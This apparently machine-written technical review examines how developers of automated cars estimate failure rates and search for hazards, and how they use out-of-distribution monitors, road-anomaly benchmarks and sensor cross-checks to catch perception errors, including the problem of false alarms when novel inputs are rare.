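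Bayesian statistics can also reduce the required test distance. Developers begin with a prior, a distribution that expresses what they believe about the failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice, puts more weight on rates near zero than a flat prior does. By the standard formulas, it reduces the distance required for a failure-free drive at the 95 per cent level from about 3.0/*r* to 1.9/*r*, a cut of over a third with no additional evidence. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior, which gives the ordinary distance, until there is an accepted way to include knowledge from earlier systems.

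Sequential testing lets developers evaluate data as they arrive and stop when the evidence is strong enough. It helps most when some failures occur, because developers do not have to restart the test after each one. It does less to shorten the minimum test distance. If the risk of passing a bad system is limited to 1 per cent, that minimum would be shorter than the failure-free distance only if developers accepted a risk of about 92 per cent or more of rejecting a good system.

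A more promising way to get information from each kilometre is to count false collision predictions, which must precede any false braking and may be far more frequent. Suppose one false prediction in fifty leads to braking. A limit of one false braking per 200,000 km then becomes one false prediction per 4,000 km, which the team could test in about 12,000 km at 95 per cent confidence. But the team first needs a reliable estimate of the one-in-fifty ratio, which takes additional data, and the error allowances of the two estimates add up. Recordings from an older car can supply those data only if its false predictions have the same distribution as the new car's, which Betschinske and colleagues say the developers would have to demonstrate.

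Extreme value analysis uses near misses to estimate how often collisions occur. Developers measure how close each situation came to a collision, fit a curve to the closest cases and extend it to the point of collision. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies by Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson whose estimates agreed with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than the failure-free test. The results depended strongly on which measure of closeness was used.

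Extrapolating from recorded near misses to collisions is a weak method for unknown unknowns, because it assumes that a collision is a more extreme version of events already in the records. If the car computes its distance to people from its own detections, the data will not include a near miss with a person the car never detected.

Suppose a vehicle has two redundant sensors, a camera and a lidar, and each misses one object in a thousand. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object once in a million, so the developers can test each sensor on thousands of objects instead of testing the pair on millions. An unknown triggering condition that affects both sensors would invalidate this calculation, and the developers would have to rule out such conditions without knowing what they are.

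### Many rare surprises

A failure-free drive gives an upper limit on the failure rate but does not reveal which scenarios would cause failures. Developers therefore also use test drives to discover hazardous scenarios and address them one by one. Whether this works depends on how the risk is distributed across scenarios.

In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman considers a heavy-tailed distribution of hazards, in which risk is spread over a large number of hazards that each occur very rarely. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that under such a distribution one cannot ignore the probability that substantial risk remains after deployment, although technical measures might still make a system acceptably safe.

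Suppose a car meets an unforeseen hazard once per 1,000 km on average, all types of hazard are equally likely and equally dangerous, and the developers fix each type perfectly the first time they see it. With *N* types, each type appears on average once per 1,000 × *N* km. The probability that a given type has not appeared after 1 million km is e^(−1,000/N), which is also the expected share of the original risk that remains.

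| Number of types | Types found and fixed after 1 million km | Share of the risk left | Surprises now occur once per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.005 per cent | 22 million km |
| 1,000 | about 630 | 37 per cent | 2,700 km |
| 100,000 | about 1,000 | 99 per cent | 1,010 km |

All three teams started with the same rate of surprises and drove the same distance. The team with 100,000 types of surprise fixed ten times as many problems as the team with 100, but its car is hardly any safer than before. To remove 90 per cent of the risk, it would have to drive about 230 million km, compared with 230,000 km for the team with 100 types.

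Real traffic presumably has some common types of surprise and many rare ones. Suppose half of the surprises come from 100 common types and the other half from 100,000 rare types. The first million kilometres of testing would then remove about half of the risk, and the second million would remove little more than half a percentage point. Progress would be rapid at first and then almost stop, which is the "ceiling" in Koopman's title.

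The calculation doesn't prove that traffic is heavy-tailed, but a team's own records can give some idea of whether it is. If new surprises keep occurring almost as often as at the start, most of the risk remains. Betschinske and colleagues also describe a method by Hauer and colleagues for estimating how likely it is that a scenario type of a given frequency is still missing from a set of driving data. A type that occurs once in 10 million km has about a 90 per cent chance of being absent from 1 million km of data. Both checks rely on someone noticing the surprises that do occur.

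The assumption that each fix removes one type is more doubtful. If developers make the car brake for any solid object in its lane, they may deal with thousands of types at once, including many that nobody has met. If every fix removed a hundred types, the case with 100,000 types would behave like the one with 1,000, and 37 per cent of the risk would remain instead of 99 per cent. Developers can also prepare for rare events before they meet them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) points out that long-tail events are often, but not always, unknown unknowns, and gives the example of the 1987 stock market crash, which a few people foresaw. The heavy tail is therefore most troublesome when hazards have little in common and people recognise them only after meeting them.

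### When the software or the traffic changes

Using test driving to find problems conflicts with using it to demonstrate safety. The failure-free formula applies only if the system stays the same throughout the drive, so strictly speaking, the count of failure-free kilometres returns to zero each time the team fixes a problem it has found.

ISO expects the average distance between unintended behaviours to rise during development as the team removes problems, and to drop again when it adds new functions. If a failure occurs early in the final test, the additional distance needed for the same confidence may exceed the original target, a result ISO cites from Littlewood and Wright. The team must not keep extending the failed test until the results improve, because every extension gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck.

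How much of the old evidence remains valid depends on the change. Manufacturers often run recorded sensor data through the new software, and Betschinske and colleagues consider this a substitute for a new drive if only the software has changed and the developers have validated the replay. A hardware change is harder to deal with because sensors with a different resolution or mounting position produce different data, and even the vehicle's vibration may affect the data. Replay is also limited when the new software drives differently. If it brakes earlier than the old version did, the recording no longer shows what other road users would have done next.

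Betschinske and colleagues warn, in discussing knowledge from earlier systems, that even small changes to a system's architecture or functions can alter its behaviour significantly. Discarding all earlier test kilometres after every correction would be too strict, but a team that wants to keep them needs an argument that the correction left the rest of the behaviour unchanged.

Traffic also changes, so older recordings may be less relevant to a new system. A million kilometres of driving recorded in a city before electric scooters arrived contain no electric scooters, so replaying the recordings cannot test how the system responds to them.

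### Searching for hazards before release

The best reply to these arguments is that developers can search for hazards, which is faster than waiting for them to turn up by chance. They can test in unusual places and conditions, examine recorded data for unexplained errors, or generate dangerous situations in simulation.

ISO suggests test drives in Las Vegas at night, where there are many light sources, and in Naples, Bangkok and rush-hour Seoul. It also suggests metal bridges, which can cause false braking with radar, and snow thrown up by a snowplough. To keep the drivers' behaviour natural, a company might tell them that they are testing the car's sound system. Because the company deliberately overrepresents difficult conditions on these drives, it cannot use the results in the failure-free formula without a correction. Importance sampling would correct them by weighting each result according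 to how common its conditions are in normal driving. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had applied it to test drives on the road.

#### Looking for unexplained errors

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), Adee, Gansch and colleagues searched recorded data for conditions that their experts had left out. A car with four lidars recorded traffic in Europe, mostly on motorways, and a neural network detected the objects. Two experts drew a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each factor. Its seven variables were weather, road condition, illumination, reflection, occlusion, truncation (an object partly outside the field of view) and missed detections.

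The researchers learned the probabilities from 80 per cent of the data and searched the rest for scenes that fit the diagram poorly. They selected a scene if more than 5 per cent of its objects had outcomes among the rarest 5 per cent. This left about 3.7 per cent of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to inspect.

In the search based on missed detections, the experts found no explanation for 29 scenes and possible triggering conditions in 33 others. Traffic density and vehicle dimensions came up 20 times each, and cars loaded on a trailer five times. The researchers then added three of the possible conditions that they had labels for to the diagram and repeated the test.

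| Candidate | Change in the number of badly explained scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | −25 per cent | Accepted |
| Motorway or town | −4 per cent | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity, such as parked or moving | +29 per cent | Rejected |

The comparison between motorway and town had little data behind it, since only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from towns. (Elsewhere the paper gives the size of the dataset as about 20,000 instances.)

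The study shows that a statistical search can direct people to a gap in their own model. But the condition it confirmed was closer to what Madala and Do call an unknown known than to an unknown unknown, because the experts had left a familiar factor, traffic density, out of the diagram. Adee and colleagues name traffic density in their introduction as something that may influence a lidar system.

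The discovery of the cars on a trailer did go beyond the parameters chosen at the start. They had no variable in the diagram and no label in the data, but a person noticed them in scenes that the statistics had singled out. Without labels, however, the researchers could not test whether the trailers caused the errors.

The method also counts an object as missed only if it appears in the labels. If both the annotators and the detector overlook a person lying on the road, the scene looks normal. Adee and colleagues also assume that the rare scenes are in the test data but not in the training data, which a random split does not ensure. They acknowledge that they cannot show that the final model is complete.

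In their earlier study, *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) did not include the step in which people look for new conditions. They used the same sensor setup and the same kind of diagram to map the lidar system's errors around the car, dividing the surroundings into cells of 20 by 10 metres and learning the probabilities for each cell. Detection was best near the car, with slightly more misses in front and on the right. A team can use such a map to decide where to test more, but could not use this one to identify new factors, because experts had fixed the factors in advance.

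#### Generating scenarios in simulation

A simulator can produce situations that are too rare or too dangerous to test on the road. In *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues (2021) propose a simulation-based procedure for approving automated cars in Singapore. They break recorded driving down into events and activities, describe these with parameters such as speeds and distances, and estimate how often each value occurs. A computer then draws new combinations of values, favouring the dangerous ends of the distributions. The paper reports no results from the procedure.

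Such a generator could use thousands of recorded lane changes to produce one that is closer and more abrupt than any of them. It could also find a hazardous combination of familiar conditions, like the white truck against a bright sky, if the simulator reproduces light and sensors well enough. But like any search through listed features, it cannot add a feature that is missing from the list, such as a pedestrian's posture.

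The lists that developers start from have such gaps. ISO's 2019 example of scenario factors includes a pedestrian who "is walking across" but not one lying on the road. It also includes a "peculiar vehicle" but doesn't describe what a simulator should draw. ISO states that the list is not comprehensive. Other ways of generating scenarios also depend on what experts already know. *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling* (2023) combines parameter values systematically and then samples within them, and Patel and colleagues list its reliance on expert knowledge as one of its challenges.

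Risk estimates also leave out scenarios that nobody has identified. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method by de Gelder and colleagues that identifies the scenarios in the operational design domain, estimates how often each occurs per hour, simulates the car's response and adds up the expected number of undesired events. If the first step misses a scenario category, the total excludes its risk. De Gelder and colleagues conclude that identifying the relevant categories needs more research.

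Even with a complete list of scenarios, a simulation tests only selected values of variables such as distance. A car may respond safely to a pedestrian at 20 and 25 metres but fail at 22. Betschinske and colleagues cite evidence that behaviour does not always change smoothly between test points. Testing at smaller intervals reduces this problem but requires more tests.

Some searches for hazardous scenarios need no list of conditions. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* mentions a proposal to run two different autopilots in the same vehicle and record the situations in which they disagree. This can expose a case that neither team of developers had imagined, but not a weakness that both autopilots share. On test drives, the case also still has to occur on the road.

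Searches before release can therefore find scenarios outside the parameters their designers chose, if they use recordings of real traffic and someone examines what does not fit those parameters. Simulation is better at exploring combinations of what people have already described. Ploeg and colleagues allow for this limit in the last step of their procedure, in which approved cars continue to send driving data to the scenario database, partly so that the database can adapt to new kinds of transport such as personal mobility devices.

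## Monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data

Because searches before release miss some hazardous scenarios, developers also equip cars with monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs during the drive. A novelty monitor, also called an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, computes a score for each camera image or lidar scan, or for each pixel or point in it. The less the input resembles the training data, the higher the score should be. If the score exceeds a threshold that the developers set beforehand, the monitor raises an alarm, and other software decides how the car responds. In principle, the monitor can react to something nobody has thought of, because it does not have to identify what it detects.

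Developers can set the threshold using ordinary driving data that they kept out of the training set. If they choose the value that 5 per cent of these inputs exceed, they fix the false alarm rate but do not learn how many novel inputs the monitor will detect. Alternatively, they can collect some novel inputs and choose the value that 95 per cent of them exceed. This fixes the detection rate for that collection, but the false alarm rate then depends on how many ordinary inputs also exceed the threshold.

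"Unlike the training data" can mean several things. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with traffic signs. A car built for Europe might meet a Chinese sign, which is outside its ODD. It might also meet a European sign that appears in few training images, or one that the network failed to learn even though the training images included it. A check that the car is inside its ODD would miss both European signs. The survey also distinguishes new classes of object from changes in how familiar things look, such as when a car trained on daytime images drives at night.

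### Scores for a single input

A classification network produces one number for each class it knows, called a logit and written *z* here. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the oldest novelty score is one minus the largest of them:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j),  score = 1 − max_k p_k

The monitor's score is one minus the highest class probability, which assumes that a network will be less confident about objects unlike its training data. If the network gives an electric scooter rider 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "cyclist", the score is 0.5. If it gives 0.99 for "pedestrian", the score is 0.01 and the monitor raises no alarm. Softmax has to divide the whole probability among the known classes, even when none of them fits.

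The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them:

E = −ln Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose a network with three classes produces the logits 9, 3 and 3 for a familiar image and 4, −2 and −2 for an unfamiliar one. Softmax gives the top class about 99.5 per cent both times, because the differences between the logits are the same. The energy is about −9 for the familiar image and −4 for the unfamiliar one, so a threshold between these values would separate the two images. But ordinary training does not guarantee that unfamiliar inputs produce small logits.

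Other scores use the network's features, the list of numbers *h* that it computes from an input before it assigns a class. Developers can record the average features μ_c of each class *c* in the training data, along with a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary. The Mahalanobis distance of a new input from the nearest class is then

d = min_c √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)]

A deviation counts for more in directions in which the training data vary little. PixOOD, a recent method of this family, stores 1,000 typical feature vectors for each class. It measures how far each small patch of the image lies from the nearest of these vectors, combines this distance with the logit, and calculates how typical the pair is of the class (de Martino, Aromolo et al., 2026, *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*). A patch receives a high score if it is not typical of any known class. Distance-based monitors can miss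 a novel object if the network computes familiar features for it, because they receive only the features.

An autoencoder is a separate network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Developers train it on familiar images and use the reconstruction error as the score:

score = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here *x* is the original image and *x̂* the rebuilt one. The autoencoder should rebuild a road well but a sofa on the road badly. De Martino and colleagues note that reconstruction methods tend to raise false alarms on complex or repetitive textures, which are hard to rebuild even when they are harmless.

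An ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately for the same task. Their disagreement can serve as a score. It is usually calculated with entropy, a measure of how widely a probability is spread:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k,  disagreement = H(average of the networks' p) − average of their H(p)

If one network gives a probability of 1 that an object is a pedestrian and another gives a probability of 1 that it is a sign, the average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69. Each network's own entropy is zero, so the disagreement, which is the difference between these values, is 0.69. If both networks are evenly split, the disagreement is zero because their outputs match, even though the case is unclear. Their outputs also match if all the networks were trained on the same images, which lacked people lying down, and all miss such a person.

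Hodge and colleagues call a monitor a filter if it is part of the model and a wrapper if it is a second algorithm around the model. A softmax filter needs almost no extra computation, but its quality depends on the network it checks. An autoencoder is more independent of that network but needs its own training and computing time.

### From a score to the planner

A proposed measure called SOTIF entropy gives the planner a graded value, whereas an alarm shows only that a score has crossed a threshold. The measure combines the entropy of the detector's output with the risk of a collision, so an unclear object in the car's lane raises the value more than an equally unclear one behind a fence. The planner can slow the car or keep a larger distance as the value rises.

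If the detector gives "pedestrian" and "plastic bag" equal probability for an object in the lane, the entropy is 0.69, compared with 0.06 if it gives one of them 99 per cent. A planner that received only the most likely label might drive over the object, while one that also received the entropy could slow down and wait for a clearer view. Entropy is therefore useful for objects that the detector has found, but not for a person whom every network in the ensemble misses, because without a detection there is no entropy to compute.

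### Scores over a window of inputs

Some changes show up more clearly in a series of inputs than in any one of them. A monitor can collect the scores of the last hundred frames and compare their distribution with that of the training data. A common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max_s |F_window(s) − F_train(s)|

*F*(*s*) is the share of scores that are no higher than *s*. In light fog, each frame might score slightly above average without crossing a threshold for single frames, but a hundred such frames would shift the whole distribution. But one strange frame in a window of a hundred can change *D* by at most 0.01, so the monitor would hardly react to an object that appears suddenly.

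Hodge and colleagues describe a related method by Kaur and colleagues for sequential data. It tests several sliding windows and combines the results with Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln *p* over the tests. Here *p* is the probability that familiar data would give a result at least as unusual. Several mildly unusual windows can together provide strong evidence that the input is unfamiliar. Window methods therefore suit gradual changes such as weather or a dirty lens, while single-frame scores suit sudden ones such as a sofa on the carriageway.

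### How researchers build road-anomaly benchmarks

Most benchmarks start from Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes with 19 standard classes. Researchers train a network on these classes and then test it on images that contain objects outside them. Annotators label every pixel of each test image as anomalous, normal or excluded from the evaluation.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) is a widely used benchmark with two parts. The anomaly track has 100 web images with 26 types of object, including animals and unknown vehicles. The obstacle track has 327 images of objects on the road, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, and scoring covers only the road area. Chan and colleagues keep the labels private and score submitted predictions themselves, so that nobody can tune a method to the labels. They also photographed 85 scenes at night and in extreme weather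 such as snowstorms, but left these out of their experiments because the scenes differed too much from the training data.

Older benchmarks have less variety or odd labels. LostAndFound, which shows small obstacles on German roads, counted children and bicycles as anomalies although the Cityscapes dataset includes them, and later users removed those images. Fishyscapes Static pastes foreign objects into ordinary scenes. ComsAmy, a newer benchmark, covers more kinds of weather but has only 468 images, according to *ClimaOoD* (2025).

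Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOSS*, recorded 12,661 lidar scans with matching camera images in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy conditions and at night. They placed objects such as chairs, ladders and shopping carts on or beside the road, and also recorded others they came across by chance. An object counts as an outlier if it belongs to none of the 19 known classes and lies on or next to the drivable surface.

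Under these definitions, a person lying on the road would be normal in the anomaly track and in DriveOSS, because "person" is a known class regardless of posture. Only the obstacle track would count the person as something to detect, because it includes every object on the road, known or unknown. A monitor could therefore score perfectly on two of the three tests without reacting to a person lying on the road, one of the most dangerous cases for a pedestrian detector to miss.

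### What the metrics mean

Every threshold gives a detection rate, the share of anomalous pixels that score above it, and a false-alarm rate, the share of normal pixels that score above it. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises the two rates over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100 per cent.

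A monitor in a car has to use a single threshold, so benchmarks also report the false-alarm rate when the monitor detects 95 per cent of anomalous pixels. The third common metric is average precision. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and average precision is its mean over all detection rates. Random guessing gives an average precision equal to the share of anomalous pixels in the data, which is often far below 1 per cent.

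AUROC can be high even when most alarms are false. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports that the softmax score reaches an AUROC of 93.1 per cent on Fishyscapes Static but an average precision of only 26.8 per cent. Normal pixels are so numerous that wrongly flagging even a small share of them can produce more false alarms than true ones.

Pixel metrics also give more weight to large objects, since a sofa covers more pixels than a brick. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) therefore also reports an object-level F1 score, which falls when a method misses objects or detects ones that aren't there. On the obstacle track, RbA has the highest average precision, at 95.1 per cent, but an F1 score of 57.4, while LR has an average precision of 92.0 per cent and an F1 score of 78.4. For a car that must avoid every obstacle, LR looks like the better choice.

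### The best results of 2025 and 2026

The basic scores do badly on the obstacle track in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues. When set to detect 95 per cent of obstacle pixels, softmax also flags 16.6 per cent of normal pixels, and an ensemble flags 77.2 per cent. The choice of network matters as much as the choice of score. A simple entropy score flags only 4.3 per cent of normal pixels when used with DINOv2, a vision network that learned general features from a very large set of images. Further training on examples of foreign objects reduces this to 1.0 per cent.

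The leading methods do much better still. The figures in the table are percentages from the comparisons by Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) in *LARAD* and by Yan and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Method | Average precision | False alarms at 95 per cent detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | LARAD | 96.6 | 2.5 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | OoDDINO | 94.5 | 0.05 |
| RoadAnomaly | PixOOD | 96.4 | 4.3 |
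| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | PixOOD | 93.6 | 0.5 |
| Fishyscapes Static | LARAD | 98.0 | 0.04 |
| DriveOSS (lidar, all weather) | LIDO | 4.4 | 32.7 |

The lowest false-alarm rates on the camera benchmarks are partly due to what the benchmarks leave out. De Martino and colleagues tested a small version of PixOOD on LostAndFound, first on the road area only, as is usual, and then on the whole image. The false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection rose from 1.8 to 70.5 per cent, and average precision fell from 87.5 to 0.2 per cent. Anomalous pixels make up about 0.12 per cent of this dataset, by Chan and colleagues' count, so an average precision of 0.2 per cent is hardly better than guessing.

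Some of those alarms may be correct, since the test counts everything off the road as normal, including things that might be unusual, but the drop is still too large to dismiss. A car could ignore alarms outside the road area, as the benchmark does, but only if its software correctly finds the edge of the road around an object it has never seen.

De Martino and colleagues ran the method at 75 images a second on an embedded computer of the kind that fits in a vehicle, but they shrank the images to 640 pixels on the longer side to reach that speed. The 87.5 per cent on LostAndFound comes from images of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so it does not show how accurate the method is at 75 images a second. In their railway test at the smaller size, average precision was 39.5 per cent, with 37.4 per cent false alarms.

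Results on DriveOSS are less encouraging than those on the camera benchmarks. LIDO, the method with the fewest false alarms, has an AUROC of 91.7 per cent, but it flags almost a third of the normal points when detecting 95 per cent of the anomalous ones. Another method has a higher average precision, 12.6 per cent, but flags every normal point at that detection rate. When Yan and colleagues let LIDO's alarms override its ordinary labels, the average overlap between predicted and true regions for the known classes fell from 41 to 23 per cent, because large parts of the familiar scene were relabelled as unknown.

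Adding cameras did not reliably improve novelty detection. For one network, it improved the recognition of known classes in familiar scenes by 13.5 percentage points but lowered the AUROC of all five novelty scores. This suggests that improving a network's perception of known things does not also improve its detection of unknown ones.

### Monitors that use language

Many false alarms come from unusual examples of known classes, such as an oddly coloured cloud that should be classed as sky. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to compare each region with the names of the known classes. For each class, the method adds the network's own confidence, weighted 0.7, the match between the region and the class name, weighted 0.2, and CLIP's match for the whole image, weighted 0.1. The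 anomaly score is one minus the highest total.

On the anomaly track, this method has a false alarm rate of 3.5 per cent at 95 per cent detection, compared with 14.6 per cent for Mask2Anomaly, an earlier method that uses only images. On the obstacle track it does slightly worse than Mask2Anomaly, with a false alarm rate of 0.6 per cent against 0.2 per cent. Language seems to help most when the evaluation includes the background, where clouds and trees cause problems.

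*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP without retraining the network. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, it raises average precision by 50 percentage points over Maskomaly, a comparable method, and reaches 75.0 per cent with text prompts for out-of-distribution objects. These prompts work best when someone can predict what kind of object might appear, so the gain is less relevant to unknown unknowns.

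A familiar object can also be dangerous because of where it is. A traffic cone in the lane looks the same as a harmless one on the roadside. Mu and colleagues argue that vision-language models have no explicit way to represent such spatial relations. They instead trained LARAD on more than 6,000 images in which they had moved ordinary background objects onto the road. These images raised average precision on RoadAnomaly from 92.1 to 94.1 per cent. LARAD takes 0.07 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about one metre. S2M, which passes its scores to a large general-purpose vision model, takes 0.28 seconds on an older card, during which the car travels about four metres.

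A vision-language model that answers in sentences could judge a whole scene as well as single objects. It might recognise that a stop sign printed on a billboard does not apply to traffic, or that a person lying on the road needs help. Its training data also covers far more than driving, so it may identify electric scooters even if the car's other networks do not. Benchmarks that score individual pixels cannot show whether it judges scenes well, because every pixel of the billboard may look normal. A fair test would need scenes that only make sense as a whole, ordinary scenes to count false alarms, and a measure of response time. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in two seconds, so a two-second delay might be acceptable for choosing a route around a blocked street but not for braking.

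### When novel inputs are rare

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if novel inputs are rare enough. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is truly novel, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of novel frames and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a frame with an alarm is novel is

(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0019

or about 0.2 per cent. At 10 frames a second, the car processes 36,000 frames an hour. Three or four of them are novel, and the monitor detects nearly all of those, but it also raises about 1,800 false alarms. No planner could brake for each of them.

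| False-alarm rate per frame | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1,800 | 0.2 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 360 | 0.9 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 36 | 9 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 4 | 49 per cent |

Raising the detection rate from 95 to 100 per cent would barely change the last column. The false-alarm rate has to fall to about the frequency of novel frames for half of the alarms to be correct.

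The best benchmark results, such as 0.05 per cent, can't be inserted into this table because they are shares of pixels. In images of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, 0.05 per cent is about 1,000 pixels per image on average. These might form one false object in every frame, or they might all belong to a few bad frames. Developers need a rule for when flagged pixels trigger an alarm, such as a minimum size, and then have to measure false alarms per hour of driving. The frequency of one in 10,000 is also an assumption, and nobody can look up the real figure for unknown unknowns.

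#### What filtering over time can repair

A simple filter waits for several alarms in a row. At 10 frames per second, if false alarms occurred independently in 5 per cent of frames, runs of three would begin only four or five times an hour, and runs of five about once in 90 hours. A novel object in view for three seconds would appear in 30 frames, so a monitor with 95 per cent detection would almost certainly still find it. Waiting for five alarms adds a delay of at least 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 6 metres.

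However, successive frames are not independent. Mu and colleagues show that LARAD mistakes a carriage and distant mountains for anomalies because neither their texture nor their position appeared in the training scenes. A mountain can stay in view for minutes, so the false alarm it causes lasts long enough to pass any filter of this kind. Filtering therefore removes flicker and sensor noise but leaves errors caused by gaps in the training data.

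Even if the filter removes all flicker, false alarms could still far outnumber correct ones. If a novel object stays in view for 30 frames, one novel frame in 10,000 means one such object in about eight hours of driving. With just one persistent false alarm an hour, the car would respond wrongly about eight times for each correct response. Waiting for more frames also does not help if a dangerous object scores low in every frame. Yan and colleagues test only single scans and leave the use of several scans to later work, so DriveOSS does not yet show how much a filter would reduce its high false-alarm rate.

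### Novelty is not error

Even a monitor that detects novelty perfectly might miss wrong predictions on familiar inputs, such as the flickering pedestrian. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that a monitor's purpose is to reject wrong predictions, whether the input is familiar or not. They define a network's scope as the inputs on which it is right, and propose judging monitors by how well they detect inputs outside that scope. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard.

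To test how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues calculated how a perfect novelty detector would perform, which they could do because they knew which images were novel. They used three sets of small images, two networks and 27 kinds of novel input, covering new classes, changes such as blur, and deliberate attacks on the network. Even when the novel images came from new classes, the detector would have missed more than 7 per cent of the networks' errors in most tests, because the networks made those errors on familiar images.

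The detector also rejected many correct answers. In one example, a network classified 93.7 per cent of the original images correctly, and still classified 55 per cent correctly after the researchers made the images much brighter. A detector that treats every brightened image as novel rejects all of the correct answers on those images. The two standards also ranked six real monitors differently, so a developer who chose a monitor for how well it detects novelty could end up with one that is worse at detecting errors.

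A novelty detector could miss a far larger share of the network's errors on the road than in the test, because that share depends on how many of the inputs are novel. Suppose again that one frame in 10,000 is novel and the network always fails on it, and that the network also fails on one familiar frame in 1,000. The network would then make about 11 errors in 10,000 frames, and a perfect novelty detector would catch one of them.

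This objection is right about how to test monitors, and developers can easily act on it because the same scores serve both purposes. Guérin and colleagues fitted one monitor without the training images that the network had got wrong, which raised the share of errors it detected from 75 to 77 per cent on average.

Novelty still matters, because developers can count errors only on images with known right answers, and a set of such images omits the scenarios that nobody has considered. When an object belongs to a class the network was not trained to recognise, any label the network gives it is wrong by definition, so the novel input also produces an error. Guérin and colleagues themselves want tests for errors to include novel inputs. A wrong label is not necessarily a hazard, since a car that mistakes a sofa for a parked vehicle will still stop. The two benchmarks that cover objects on or beside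 the road therefore measure danger more closely than a test that counts all wrong labels.

### Anomalies that someone chose

The other objection is that developers tune and test a monitor on anomalies they have already collected, so the monitor has unknown unknowns of its own. A threshold that detects 95 per cent of chairs, ladders and shopping carts may still miss a load of ice falling from a truck.

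Results for the same method on different benchmarks support this worry. In the comparison by Mu and colleagues, PixOOD has a false alarm rate of 4.3 per cent at 95 per cent detection on RoadAnomaly but 54.3 per cent on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Shoeb and colleagues report that RbA's rate is 0.08 per cent on the obstacle track but 22.6 per cent on a cleaned version of LostAndFound, although both tests consist of objects on roads.

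Training on examples of anomalies can make the dependence worse. Many methods paste objects from general image collections into street scenes and teach the network to give them high scores, a technique called outlier exposure. Shoeb and colleagues warn that the network may overfit to those examples. PEBAL, which uses the technique, has an average precision of 92.1 per cent on Fishyscapes Static, where the anomalies are also pasted in, but 5.0 per cent on the real objects of the obstacle track.

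LARAD has a similar trade-off. Mu and colleagues trained it to detect objects in the wrong place, and it scores highest on several benchmarks. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, however, its average precision is 77.8 per cent, compared with 93.6 per cent for PixOOD. Mu and colleagues attribute the gap to LARAD's reliance on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

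Developers can avoid part of the problem by setting the threshold on normal driving alone. They then know roughly how many false alarms to expect, as long as the roads and weather stay similar, and no choice of anomalies has influenced the threshold. PixOOD also learns only from normal data, and its results on LostAndFound show that a method can detect objects for which it had no examples. However, developers cannot obtain a detection rate for the road in this way. The 31 types of object in the obstacle track are those that the researchers found or thought of, not a random sample of the unexpected things vehicles will meet. A result of 95 per cent on them is good evidence that a monitor reacts to many kinds of solid object on a plain road surface, but weak evidence that it detects other departures from normal traffic, such as a familiar vehicle moving at an unfamiliar speed.

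## Monitors that check perception against other sensors and rules

Engineers can also check perception without measuring novelty, by looking for contradictions between two sensors, between successive moments, or between an output and a written rule. If a lidar reports a solid object ten metres ahead while the camera's detector reports an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the object is.

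Contradictions are especially useful for finding missed objects. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar detectors, points out that a missed object may leave no candidate detection, and so no confidence score to check.

### Comparing two object lists

Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany developed a function monitor that compares a camera's detections with a lidar's. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) derives the monitor from the requirement that at least two sources of sensor data must consistently detect the objects in a region around the car. Each detector outputs a list with every object's class, width, height, distance, time stamp and confidence.

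The monitor first computes the region, or safe zone, from values such as the car's speed, steering angle, size and braking. The zone extends in the direction of travel. A simple estimate of the length it needs is the stopping distance of a car that travels at speed *v*, reacts after time *t* and brakes at rate *a*:

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

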